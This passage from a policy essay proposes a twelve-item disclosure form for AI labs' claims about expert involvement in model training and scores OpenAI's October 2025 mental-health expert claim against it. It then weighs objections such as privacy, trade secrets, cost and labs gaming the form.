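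| Part of the claim | Item | What the lab provides | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Tasks | How many experts did each task, and when | Public |
| Existence | Roster | Names, licenses and payment records | Auditors only |
| Competence | Backgrounds | Professions and specialties for each task; countries and languages | Public |
| Competence | Terms | How the lab recruited and paid the experts, their other ties to it, and what they may say in public | Public |
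| Amount | Workload | Total hours and items, the median per person, and the share done by the busiest tenth | Public |
| Amount | Work logs | Each person's work, with dates and model versions | Auditors only |
| Influence | Route into training | How much of the experts' work became training examples, rewards or policy, and how much served only for testing | Public |
| Influence | Refusals | How many recommendations the lab accepted and refused, with reasons for the important refusals | Public |
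| Influence | Advice log | Every recommendation, the lab's earlier plan and its answer | Auditors only |
| Effect | Results | Counts of good and bad responses before and after, by model version | Public |
| Effect | Graders | Who or what graded, how often experts agreed, and how well automated graders matched them | Public |
| Effect | Test materials | Prompts, responses and full taxonomies | Auditors only |

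The records for auditors are mainly for checking the public items. For example, an auditor with the advice log would notice if a lab had left an important refusal out of its public list. STREAM similarly lets a lab leave out sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, that then vouches for them.

The items on refusals and on how experts' input reached training deserve the most attention, because a lab that held only a few meetings with experts would find them the hardest to complete convincingly.

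### The form for OpenAI's October 2025 claim

In this example, an item for auditors counts as disclosed only if OpenAI has named an independent auditor who saw the records. The entries are based on the announcement and the addendum.

| Item | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Partly disclosed | OpenAI listed four tasks and a total of more than 170 experts, but not how many did each |
| Roster | Not disclosed | It published no list and named no auditor who had checked one |
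| Backgrounds | Partly disclosed | It named three kinds of clinician, but not how many of each or what they did |
| Terms | Not disclosed | It didn't describe recruitment, pay, other ties or contracts |
| Workload | Partly disclosed | It reported over 1,800 reviewed responses, but no hours or figures per person |
| Work logs | Not disclosed | It named no auditor who had seen them |
| Route into training | Partly disclosed | It said experts reviewed its policies, but not whether it trained on the replies they wrote |
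| Refusals | Not disclosed | It didn't mention any advice it had turned down |
| Advice log | Not disclosed | It named no auditor who had seen one |
| Results | Partly disclosed | It gave relative reductions and automated scores, but no failure rates for real traffic or the clinicians' comparison |
| Graders | Partly disclosed | It gave a range for clinicians' agreement, but didn't identify the automated graders |
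| Test materials | Not disclosed | It kept the prompts and full taxonomies private and named no auditor who had seen them |

OpenAI didn't fully disclose any of the twelve items, but nobody had asked it to report on them. Most other labs that make claims about experts probably leave out more of them.

OpenAI could fill several of the gaps with little work. A spreadsheet with one row per expert, listing profession, specialty, country, languages, tasks, dates, hours and items completed, would give it what it needs to complete the items on tasks, backgrounds and workload. The refusals would take longer to document if nobody recorded them at the time, but OpenAI did keep that kind of record when outsiders reviewed its gpt-oss tests.

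### Objections to disclosure

Only auditors would see the clinicians' names on the form, because clinicians could face harassment, but a detailed public table can also identify people. A table covering five professions, four tasks and ten countries would have 200 cells, more than the number of experts OpenAI had, which would leave many cells with one person or nobody. STREAM lets labs omit details likely to identify individual graders, and Staufer and colleagues suggest reporting evaluators' backgrounds as totals. A lab could publish professions by task in one table and countries in another, but readers could not then tell, for example, whether a Brazilian psychiatrist had rated any replies or had only attended a meeting.

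Labs also worry that published test prompts will end up in training data, so under the form, only auditors see the test materials. This means outsiders can't rerun the test or judge how hard it was. STREAM partly addresses this by requiring a lab to publish at least one sample question and answer, with dangerous details removed. For full credit, the lab must also say whether the sample is typical. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions in any of the three reports they examined.

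A lab could also release the whole test once it stops using it. By August 2026, OpenAI had dropped its October 2025 tests of mental health and emotional reliance from its standard set, so it may now be able to publish those prompts after removing anything that came from real users. Outsiders would get the evidence late, but they could still check whether the original claim was fair.

The route into training is the item most likely to contain trade secrets, because competitors could learn something about how a lab trains its models from exact amounts of data. A lab could publish a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 replies by clinicians, and give auditors the exact number. Readers would lose precision but would still know that the lab had trained on the replies. IBM's perfect score on data and computing shows that a developer can disclose a great deal about its training, though IBM may have less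 to lose from this than a lab competing to build the strongest model.

Secrecy is a much weaker reason for leaving out refusals. Suppose a lab declined to put a hotline number in every reply about sadness because testers found it dismissive. Publishing that would give competitors very little, though it might embarrass the lab if the decision turned out badly. If a refusal involves a real secret, the lab could redact the secret and let an auditor confirm the reason. The public would then have to trust the auditor on that refusal.

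Company size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to disclosure. AI21 Labs, a far smaller company than Google, scored 66 on the index, while a group of seven that included Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36. The burden on smaller developers is still a reasonable concern, and one company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report. But McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of STREAM's criteria, and they provide a three-page template.

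The audit is the expensive part of the form. A developer that consulted five clinicians could skip the work logs and the advice log, and instead publish a short signed statement from each clinician about what they did and whether the company followed their advice. This would cost almost nothing, but it would be weaker evidence because no independent party would have counted the work.

The hardest objection to answer is that labs will try to look good on the form. A lab could pad the workload with thousands of easy ratings, or collect trivial recommendations so that it has plenty to accept. It could raise the agreement rate by throwing out disputed responses. If clinicians agree on 74 percent of responses and the lab discards half of the rest, agreement rises to 85 percent even though no clinician has changed their judgment.

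Specific questions help with this. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately chose concrete questions, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key, over vague ones, such as whether a report describes how a test was developed. Similarly, the item on graders could require labs to state how many responses were discarded and why, and the item on workload could separate hard cases from easy ones. These changes would make the form longer and the problem of cost worse.

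Changing the questions regularly would also make them harder to game, but it would make trends harder to interpret, as with the index's fall from 58 to 41. It might be better to keep the public questions fixed and let auditors choose a few extra checks that the lab doesn't know about in advance. Readers couldn't compare labs on those checks, since each lab would face different ones.
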